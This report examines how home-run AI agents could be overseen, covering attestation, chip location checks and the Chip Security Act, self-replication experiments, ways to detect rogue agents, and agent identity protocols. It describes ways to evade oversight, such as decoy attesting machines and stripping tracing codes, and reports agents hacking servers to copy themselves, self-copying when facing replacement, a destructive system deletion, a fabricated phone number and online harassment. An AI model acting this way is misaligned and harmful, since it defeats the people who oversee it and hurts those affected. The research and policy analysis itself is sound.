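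Under AEGIS, an agent could rewrite its prompt every minute without invalidating anything, as long as its actions stayed within the list. In tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, usually in under a second. The limits alone caught 75% of attacks in one comparison, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. But the design assumes that the defender controls the cluster and that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights. The owner of a home computer has those rights, so AEGIS could restrain the agent there but not its owner.

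### Controls in the chip itself

Some proposals would build controls into AI chips so that the controls work whatever software the owner installs. Most of this work concerns smuggling and international agreements, not agents that people run at home.

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km per second. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the time, t, for the round trip:

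distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away. Beijing is about 4,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but it can't look closer unless someone has copied its key. This check shows roughly where a chip is, but it doesn't show anything about the software on it.

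A chip with an expiring licence would stop working, or slow down, unless it regularly received a new signed permission. Unlike a location check, this would let the issuer act against an agent on a private machine by refusing to renew the chip's licence. But the issuer would first have to know which chip the agent was using, and everything else on that machine would stop too.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more ambitious idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes them in a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor an AI chip's work and enforce agreed rules, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The rules could change over time, which makes the guarantees flexible. The technical part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled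 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers frontier AI chips rather than gaming cards and considers building the processor into new chips, adding hardware to existing ones, and changing only firmware or software.

Restricting a chip to approved models would raise the same problem as attestation. If an agent retrained its model, the new weights would have a new fingerprint, and the chip would have to either refuse them or run an unknown model.

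### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks or something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, said a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act.

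*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, which supporters expected in December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point.

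The requirements of the Chip Security Act have changed between versions. The Senate bill gives chipmakers 180 days to add location verification to the chips they export, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. The House committee's version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a signal-based location check or periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back before the inspection.

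An industry group and a sponsor of the bill disagree about whether location checks are ready for use. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, but he has nothing in writing to support it. NVIDIA didn't comment.

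As introduced, the bill covers chips and computers in two US export classes, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These classes depend largely on performance, so a fast enough chip can be covered even if people buy it for games. US export restrictions based on these classes have covered the RTX 4090 gaming card since 2023. If the final law uses the same classes, it would probably apply to exports of the fastest gaming cards but not to most others.

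It would also leave out many machines that can run an agent. The House text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It doesn't cover a card that an American buys in an American shop, or one that is already in Germany when the rules take effect, unless its owner resells it. A manufacturer could offer new firmware for old cards, but an owner who wanted to avoid the check could decline to install it. Unlocked cards would stay in use for years, and those that can run a 27-billion-parameter model today would still be able to run it.

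The bill's immediate requirements concern where a chip is, but according to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill also includes a study of "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is doing. Commerce could later require such checks on covered chips. They would come closer to overseeing an agent, but would still apply only to new exports.

### Physical possession

An owner at home has physical access to the machine, which weakens every scheme that depends on hidden keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers put a device between a server's memory modules and their slots and extracted secrets from TEEs. Both attacks work because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Anyone with a machine's signing key can sign false evidence about what software the machine ran.

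In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. The consumer version of SGX had resisted them because it encrypted the data differently at every write, but Intel has discontinued that version.

Defenders of attestation can reply that such attacks require skill, equipment and access to the machine, so they won't help an agent trying to escape its own gate, or an owner who merely finds the gate annoying. Verifiers can also stop accepting a key once they know it has been extracted. These are good answers for servers in a guarded data centre, but weaker ones for a private owner who means to avoid oversight, since that person can take as long as necessary and has no reason to report an extracted key.

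### Owners' freedom and privacy

Many people object to attestation even where it works, because it intentionally puts part of a computer outside its owner's control. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases the owner must not be able to modify the attesting component or extract its keys. In one of their examples, a manufacturer releases an AI model only to approved devices, so that even the customers who bought the devices can't inspect it.

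If important services required attestation, whoever wrote the list of approved software would in effect decide what people could run. If an owner fixed a security flaw in OpenClaw, the modified software would fail the check until somebody added the new version to the list, and the owners of its dozens of derivatives might never get approval. Some banking apps already won't run on a phone whose owner has replaced the operating system.

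Supporters reply, correctly, that attestation only reports what is running and, unlike an expiring licence, doesn't prevent anyone from running anything. That is less reassuring if a person can't bank or send email without a good report. A better reply is that the attested part can be small. With a TEE, a verifier can check the gate alone and leave the rest of the computer to its owner. A TPM can't offer this, because an administrator could tamper with the gate after start-up, so the verifier would have to insist on an operating system that prevents tampering. The less intrusive option therefore needs hardware that most homes don't have.

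Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation evidence can reveal personal details and can help attackers by showing that a device runs software with known flaws. Direct Anonymous Attestation addresses part of this problem by letting a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. It doesn't resolve the complaint about approved software, since an anonymous device running unapproved software still fails. The anonymity can also make it harder for a service to recognise a machine whose agent has caused trouble before.

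The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that using signal timing to check a chip's location protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. The basic check supports this to some extent, because it locates the chip only to within several hundred kilometres and gives the server no information about prompts or files. Workload verification would be much harder to defend on privacy grounds.

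These objections are weak when the owner is also the verifier. A cooperative owner with suitable hardware could use a phone to request an attestation from their home computer and check whether the agent or an intruder had replaced the gate. The owner would write the list of approved software, and no company would receive the result.

### Machines that want nothing from a verifier

An owner can also refuse a request for attestation. Birkholz and colleagues describe attestation as a basis for decisions such as whether to admit a device to a network or send it medical records. An owner who doesn't need access of this kind loses nothing by refusing. An agent that edits files, retrains its model and runs programs on a private computer may never be checked by a verifier.

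Most agents that affect other people need an outside service, such as an email account or a place to publish. The matplotlib agent needed GitHub, which could have asked for attestation evidence before accepting code or hosting a blog. Websites and online services could refuse access to agents that don't provide such evidence, though whether they should is a separate question.

Even then, an owner could keep an approved machine to answer challenges and run the real agent on another. The approved machine would correctly report that its gate was running, but the unapproved one would send it the text to write. Including a hash of each message in the signed reply, as Jin and colleagues do, would prove that the message came through the approved program, but not who had composed the request. To find the other machine, an outsider would need traces the agent leaves elsewhere.

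## Looking for uncontrolled agents from outside

Remote attestation works only if someone agrees to answer the verifier, and no one will do that for an agent that has escaped its owner's control and keeps itself running on computers it has rented or broken into. In published tests, open-weight models have copied themselves between poorly protected servers, but no public test has shown an agent that also finds its own targets and covers its own costs. The signal experts trust most for finding such agents is traffic to the companies that run frontier models, but an agent that runs its own model doesn't produce any.

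### An agent without an owner

Suppose an owner gives a local agent a long-running job and access to a payment account, and later decides to shut the agent down. By then it has rented a server and started a second copy of itself there. Unplugging the home computer stops only the first copy. The second pays for its server by doing small programming jobs, rewrites its own instructions when something fails, and starts a third copy.

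To keep running uncontrolled, an agent must get access to more computers, copy its weights and scaffold to them, get the model running on unfamiliar hardware, find money or do without it, and avoid shutdown. If it uses a hosted model, it would first have to steal the weights from the developer, but an agent that uses an open-weight model already has them. In a 2024 analysis of "rogue replication", METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right.

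### What replication tests have found

Early tests measured these abilities separately. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of them, Anthropic's hosted Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more than half the tasks, where solving a task meant succeeding at least once in ten tries. The tasks covered obtaining resources, extracting weights, setting up a model and persisting, but no run combined all four. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) examined whether copies could also persist and work in different computing environments, and found that models had trouble keeping track of context and making decisions across several agents.

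*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could complete the whole sequence of breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server, copying a model and scaffold there, and getting the copy to answer requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model doing the work | Where it ran | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
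| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 data-centre GPU | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hosted | 36 | 29 (81%) |

The hosted models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. In a separate run, after a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it.

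The targets were easy because each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent had the flaw's location. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. The experiment is strong evidence that a 27-billion-parameter model can do the copying, but much weaker evidence that it could survive on the open internet.

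There is less evidence about money. Renting an A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month, and Bollinger and colleagues found little research on whether agents can earn that much. They describe an experiment, CRUX, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000. A human intervened once, which turned out to be unnecessary. The agent cut its running costs to a tenth without being asked. It also made up a phone number instead of asking for the real one, which the researchers noticed only when they read the logs afterwards. An agent that can do this can probably open accounts and handle routine paperwork, but this one was spending money and didn't have to earn any.

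None of these tests measures whether an agent would try to replicate without instructions. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's scores for replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have seen models try to copy themselves under pressure, such as when told they were about to be replaced. The podcast host Wiblin, discussing a later METR report on rogue deployments inside AI companies, suggests that models could have a motive even without a wish to survive, because developers train them to pursue solutions aggressively and more computing power can help with that. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who would deliberately start such an agent.

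AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Two threat models from Arcadia Impact

In a study published through Arcadia Impact in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues examined whether outsiders could detect an uncontrolled agent using public or nearly public information. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and investigations based on open sources.

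Their first threat model is a power-seeking agent. In their example, an agent inside an AI company obtains extra computing power through legitimate-looking requests, copies its weights to outside servers before an evaluation that might change it, and later pays for computing with money it earns by reporting software flaws. The second is institutional compromise. In the example, a defence ministry gives an agent control over military supplies, and the agent gradually starts making decisions that its commanders never intended, while giving explanations that satisfy them. Months later, troops run short of supplies in a battle.

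The study treats the second threat as nearer because it requires only abilities that agents already have. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix, decided to delete and rebuild the whole live system, and caused a 13-hour outage.

An agent on its owner's hardware fits each model only partly. It starts with access its owner granted, as in the second model. If it then rents a server and copies itself there, it matches the first, except that it didn't have to escape from a company. The study also excludes deliberate misuse, so it doesn't cover an owner who deliberately releases an agent.

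How much an outsider can see depends on where the agent runs:

| Deployment | What an outsider might see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, run by an organisation | Mistakes, such as an exposed log or control panel | The provider and the organisation |
| Hosted, inside a vendor's product | The vendor's security record and any published list of components | The vendor |
| Hybrid | Connections to a model provider | The provider and the owner |
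| Fully local | Occasional traces in public code or leaked data | The owner |

A hosted agent is almost as hard for a journalist or researcher to see as a local one. The important difference is that a government or court can ask a hosted agent's provider for its records. If a local agent's owner has lost control of it, there may be nobody useful to ask.

### Watching traffic to model providers

Before a hybrid agent can use its model, its computer normally looks up the provider's network address and opens an encrypted connection. The network operator can see both steps, along with the timing and amount of data, but can't read the prompts. An agent that takes hundreds of steps makes hundreds of requests. Few companies run frontier models, so a short list of addresses would cover much of this traffic.

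Bollinger and colleagues conclude that an agent's contact with a remote model is the best signal available. An agent can change its writing style or be active only during office hours, but it can't use a remote model to reason without contacting it. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called this signal "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

The evidence for this conclusion is limited, since the study's chapter on infrastructure draws on only four interviews. One interviewee, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by their technical traces. So many programs now contact model providers that only unusual volume or timing would stand out. The method also requires access to network traffic, which internet providers and some government agencies have but ordinary researchers don't.

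If a hybrid agent switches to a local model, its requests to the remote model stop, and an observer can't tell whether the agent has switched or its owner has uninstalled it. The study rates the traces of a fully local agent that are visible from outside as "close to zero". When the agent uses the web, its traffic comes from the same machine, browser and connection as its owner's.

That judgement is right about the agent's reasoning but too strong for an agent that deals with other people. The matplotlib agent was a hybrid, but its blog post and code would have been just as public if its model had run locally. Outsiders can't see the period before such an act, when the agent may be rewriting its instructions or retraining its model.

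### Whether a harmful agent needs a data centre

The study offers some reassurance about local agents. According to the cybersecurity director, a frontier-level model needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and a mixture-of-experts model can need 72 or more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token but have to keep all of them in memory. The software engineer said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 were "really not that smart".

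Kimi K3 needs about 18 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, even at 4 bits per parameter. Anyone who owns or rents that many can run it, so the requirement doesn't force every agent to go through the same few providers.

It is also a requirement for matching the frontier, which keeps moving. The ability needed for a particular kind of harm stays roughly the same, so small models can reach it without ever catching up with the best ones. In Air and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-27B on one GPU matched the hosted GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and did far better than GPT-5 from August 2025, which never produced a working copy.

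Air and colleagues say this makes replication possible on consumer hardware, because a 27-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming card, but they didn't test it on one. Their GPU had 80 GB of memory, two and a half times as much as an RTX 5090, and runs still often failed because the agent's conversation outgrew the model's context, so the success rate on a gaming card would probably be lower.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested hardware with no data-centre GPU. They split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take 43 minutes. In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

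They also built a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 was installing a model with only 8 billion parameters, so the test didn't show that a small agent can copy itself or that GLM-5.2 can fit on a TV box. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

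*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models set themselves up successfully in 45% of cases in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84%. This bears directly on self-modification, because a growing file of advice was enough to raise the success rate without changing the weights.

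Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers had told the agents to spread, and the target devices didn't require a password. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they describe the results as an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

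A network of such devices would also be weak. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the researchers' comparison with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies, but together they would have only as much computing power as about 40 H100 GPUs. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network and few homes have 15 of them.

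The need for many GPUs is a good reason to doubt that an ownerless agent could soon do frontier-level research or hacking on people's home computers. But such an agent could still do harm, because harassing a volunteer, sending fraudulent emails or exploiting an old flaw in an unpatched device doesn't take a frontier model.

### Other traces and false alarms

An agent that writes software may leave commits, leaked passwords or characteristic mistakes in public code. But millions of people now write code with AI help, so these traces seldom show that an agent is acting alone. One interviewee also said that developers increasingly keep AI-modified code private because they don't trust its quality enough to put their names to it.

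Payments can reveal an agent that rents computers, but automated payments to cloud companies are routine. An agent that breaks into computers doesn't pay for them, and one that runs on its owner's machine adds only to the electricity bill.

A cloud company has a better view of its own hardware and could notice large file transfers, heavy GPU use, a newly installed model and scans for other machines. Air and colleagues point out that the first three are normal for customers who work with AI. Some of their agents also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, and such a download looks like any other. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In ten days, a chain that took an hour per step could pass through 240 machines, if it found that many.

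Home devices may be easier to monitor in this respect. A TV box would rarely need to send several gigabytes to a stranger's TV box, so internet providers could spot the transfer and quarantine the customer's connection. Infections would also spread more slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, a single infection would take about nine weeks to reach two million devices, even if nobody removed any.

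The study's three experts on agent behaviour put most trust in signs found in what an agent produces, such as work far more thorough than the task needs or great skill applied to a trivial goal. For example, an agent might disguise an entire program where a human intruder might disguise only one function. These signs are plausible, but the experts had no confirmed case of a rogue agent to check them against. Another suggested sign is that an agent might repair the flaw it used to get in so that nobody else could follow. That sign would also catch human-written malware, such as the Welchia worm, which was already doing this in 2003.

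Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because uncontrolled agents are presumably rare. Suppose a country has 10 million computers with AI traffic, and 100 of them run an uncontrolled agent. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### The privacy cost of wider monitoring

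To check those 10,000 alarms, somebody would have to question the owners or inspect their computers. The traffic records are already sensitive, since they show who uses which AI service and when. Extending the search to local agents would be far more intrusive, because the useful evidence is in records on the machine of which files and programs the agent opened, and those records also show what the owner was doing.

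Bollinger and colleagues propose a voluntary database to which owners of local agents would contribute such logs. Cooperative owners might join if the software removed personal details first. The database could help researchers learn what normal agents look like, which would reduce false alarms. But an owner who wants to avoid oversight won't contribute, and an agent with control of the machine could falsify the logs before sending them.

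Reports from victims intrude much less on privacy, because the person who reports an abusive email or a suspicious code change already has a copy of it. When an agent runs locally, such a report may be the only outside record that anything happened. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, but the study found no government or company that had committed to investigating them. A victim also has to realise that an agent was involved, and even then may be unable to find out whose it was.

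## Agent identification at websites and online services

Code repositories, payment firms and social networks can set conditions for the agents that use them, such as requiring an agent to identify itself and its owner, even if the agent's model runs on the owner's computer. By late 2026, engineers had a working way to sign an agent's web requests, but nobody had settled how to tie an agent to a person or what an identifier means once the agent has rewritten itself.

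### Identifiers, signatures and delegation

After an agent attacked him online, Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to enforce those rules. He argued that reputation keeps people honest only if others know whom to punish or ignore.

Researchers had made similar proposals earlier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested a unique identifier for each agent, linked to its user and developers, and an "agent card" with further information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They thought IDs were most justified for systems that make payments or contact real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that an ID would let a service act against the one agent causing harm, much as an operating system can stop one program by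 its process number.

A bare label is easy to copy, so an ID needs some proof behind it. Web Bot Auth, a draft protocol from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses digital signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. The agent's software holds a private key, k, and the matching public key is at a web address, u. In its simplest form, the signature on a request is

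σ = Sign_k(site, u, t₁, t₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the signature begins and expires. The website fetches the public key from u and checks the signature. This is more dependable than the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can fake, or its network address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers.

The signature shows which key signed a request, but not what the owner allowed. A delegated credential records that permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which a login service issues a token recording that a user has authorised an agent to do certain tasks. Many owners currently give the agent their own password instead. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, pointed out that the website's logs then don't show whether the agent or its owner acted.

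A registry would let websites look up agents. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, proposes a card on which an agent's operator lists its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Operators write these entries themselves, so a dishonest operator could describe a spam agent as a research tool.

### One request and one complaint

Suppose a local agent wants to comment on a code-hosting site that accepts both signatures and delegated credentials.

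1. The owner creates a pair of keys, publishes the public one on a personal website, and puts the private one in a signing program that the agent can't read or alter.
2. The owner logs in to the code-hosting site and authorises the agent to comment on three projects for a week. The site issues a token with those limits.
3. The agent writes a comment. The signing program signs the request and sends it with the token.
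4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the site couldn't obtain the key, "unverified".
5. If the signature is good, the site checks that the token covers this project and applies its own rules, such as a limit on comments per hour. It then publishes the comment, labelled as an agent's.

If the comment is abusive and a maintainer complains, the site can look up the token, cancel it and contact the owner. It doesn't have to tell the maintainer who the owner is, though a court might order it to. Web Bot Auth provides only the signature, so the site would need another source for the token system and the complaints procedure.

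The owner could still dispute the complaint, because the simplest signature covers the name of the site and not the text of the comment. Until it expires, anyone who gets hold of it can attach it to a different comment on the same site. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, recommends about a minute, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on the protocol. A site that wants usable evidence should ask for a signature that also covers the page and a hash of the comment:

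σ = Sign_k(site, page, H(comment), u, t₁, t₂)

The draft permits this but doesn't require it, since most automated requests only read pages. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, worried that the signatures might not be secure enough for this use and suggested tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove the public key from the web, but sites may keep using a stored copy (for a day, in the draft's example). A site can block the address immediately once notified of the theft, but the owner would have to notify each site separately.

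### Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

Most agents won't carry an identifier any time soon. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace some of them after they have caused harm. The method relies on the fact that what an agent reads usually ends up in a request to its model.

Suppose an unknown agent is harassing a maintainer. The maintainer reports it to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which replies to the agent with a message containing an odd reference code, like RMA-7T4Q19. The body then asks model providers to search for the code in their logs from the few minutes when the agent probably read the message. The last six characters alone allow 36⁶ combinations, about 2.2 billion, so an accidental match is very unlikely. The provider that finds the code knows which account to warn or suspend.

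An owner who expects such a code can remove it by having another program rewrite incoming text before the model sees it. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use the meaning of the message as the marker, for example an unusual combination of topic and tone. If the program removes that too, the agent loses information it needs for its task. In tests on real agents, exact codes worked almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to hide, and the researchers report that the markers based on meaning survived rewriting.

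This could have worked on the matplotlib agent, which kept reading comments for days and used hosted models. However, its owner switched between several providers, so each would have had to search its logs. The method also depends on providers keeping logs, which OpenAI doesn't do for customers with zero data retention. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose model runs on the owner's hardware, because no provider receives the code. For those agents, an identifier or an account at the affected service may be the only link to a person.

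### What NIST and large services have produced

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a short paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It lists existing standards that might suit agents, mostly ones that companies use for logins and permissions, and includes dozens of questions for the public. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

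In August NIST published a blog post, *Back to the Future*, about bad habits such as sharing passwords with agents. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting access tokens, which applies to people's logins as well as agents'. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments, a resource hub and an open invitation for feedback. NIST was planning a practice guide with worked examples but hadn't released it.

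Even a finished guide might not help much with agents that people run at home. Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents inside organisations and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", which would include a stranger's OpenClaw agent visiting a website. NIST acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this as an early effort.

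Adoption by large services is patchy. Cloudflare checks Web Bot Auth signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, so websites behind it can use them without writing their own software. Forkast's *What is agent identity*, a mid-2026 overview, also lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Okta for AI Agents, which companies use to manage their own agents. The overview found no ratified standard for agent identity. The IETF working group had aimed to send its specifications for final review by the end of April, but it adopted the signature draft as an official document only on 1 September.

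The US government hasn't solved this problem for its own AI agents either. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that US agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

### What an identifier means after a self-edit

A Web Bot Auth identifier stays the same however much the agent changes. Suppose an agent makes 200 useful contributions under one web address and then rewrites its persona file. Its next request still has the same address and a valid signature. If the site has relaxed its limits because of the agent's good record, the relaxed limits also apply to the new persona, even though that record was built under the old one. Meunier and Major want a site to be able to recognise a party it has dealt with before, but they state that a signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign.

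The identifier could instead depend on the agent's software, or on a gate that checks the agent's edits to itself and can prove to the site that the gate is running.

| Identifier tied to | After a self-edit | What the service can rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Stays the same | Somebody to contact or exclude | The agent may behave differently |
| A software version | Changes | The software is the version it approved | Every edit erases the agent's record |
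| An attested gate | Stays the same | Edits passed a known set of tests | Few home computers can prove it |

Tying the identifier to a software version suits a product that changes twice a year, but websites would treat an agent that edits itself every day as new after each edit. An attested gate would be better if the hardware it requires were common.

For now, identifying an agent by its owner is the most sensible choice. If owners have to answer for every version of an agent, they have a reason to check the edits it makes to itself. Similarly, customers can hold a company responsible even after all its staff have changed.

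The permissions can then be short-lived. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommended to NIST that an agent have a lasting identity and temporary permissions for particular tasks. In the example above, the token lasts a week and covers three projects, which limits the damage from a bad self-edit. SpruceID would tie the identity to the agent's hardware and software as well as to its owner, but a self-modifying agent's identity is better not tied to its software. The time limit would also achieve little if an inattentive owner renewed the permissions automatically.

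Whichever option a service chooses, the agent mustn't have access to the private key. Otherwise it could give the key to a modified copy of itself on another machine, and both would have the same identity. NIST warns that people often leave credentials unprotected in settings files, logs and Markdown files, which is the format OpenClaw uses for its instructions and memories.

### Agents that pass as people

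The most obvious objection is that an agent can avoid identifying itself by logging in with its owner's account and using an ordinary browser. NIST concedes that a business may then struggle to tell the agent from a human. Meunier and Major say a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature, since most requests have none.

A service can require identifiers where it expects only agents, such as in a purchasing channel built for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that this is harder for services that also have other kinds of users. To refuse unidentified agents, an ordinary website would have to make its human visitors prove they are human.

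Supporters can reply that identification is useful even if it isn't universal. A site could offer higher rate limits and fewer interruptions to agents that sign their requests, which would attract cooperative owners and leave less unexplained traffic to examine. Inattentive owners would be included if their software signed requests by default. But uncooperative owners would forgo these benefits and leave their agents unidentified.

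Owners can also lend credentials. Some newer tokens work only with a private key, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. But an owner can still use the key to sign requests for somebody else's agent. The lender would get the blame for any abuse, which deters lending only if the identity is worth keeping.

New identities are cheap, and Meunier and Major do not try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. If a domain name costs $10 and a site blocks it after 1,000 spam messages, each message has cost one cent. If the site allows only five messages from an address with no track record, each costs $2. But some hosts give out addresses for free, and blocking a whole host would also block its innocent users.

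### Anonymous users and powerful platforms

Strict identification would affect people as well as agents. If a forum demanded proof of identity from everyone to keep out unidentified agents, a whistleblower or someone asking about an illness might stay away. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to a particular person and suggest names for roles or companies instead. This works for a search engine's crawler, but a home agent usually has one owner. Whatever the agent's name, a lasting address would link that person's activity across every site it visits. A separate address for each site would prevent this, but the agent would start without a reputation every time.

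A service can sometimes hold an agent's owner accountable without knowing the owner's name. When Shambaugh looked for the owner of the agent that attacked him, he asked anyone claiming to own it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An owner could thus prove control of the agent while staying anonymous. A service could accept pseudonymous owners in the same way and ask for a legal name only when money or a serious complaint was involved.

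Identification could also give large companies more power. One author of the Web Bot Auth draft works at Cloudflare and the other at Google, and staff from Cloudflare and Amazon helped write the registry draft. A widely used list of accepted agents would give whoever maintained it the same kind of power as a list of approved software for attestation. The protocol offers real protection against this, because anyone can publish a key and any website can check it without a central authority. But many small websites will probably accept whatever their security company recommends, and a person with a home-made agent may have trouble getting onto the list.

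### Judging conduct instead

Some of these problems disappear if services judge what an account does, regardless of whether a person or an agent is behind it. Personal attacks break a forum's rules and bad code changes are bad no matter who wrote them. Chocron and colleagues, who want better tracing, agree that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans" and that human attackers are also hard to trace. Judging conduct works on agents that hide what they are, doesn't require anonymous users to prove anything, and isn't affected by self-modification, because it doesn't rely on the agent staying the same.

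With this approach, the service usually has to wait for something bad to happen before it can act. Because an agent can act faster and open more accounts than a person, a rule that gives every account a second chance may be fair to humans but far too generous to agents. Agents would also add cases for investigators who already struggle with the number of human ones.

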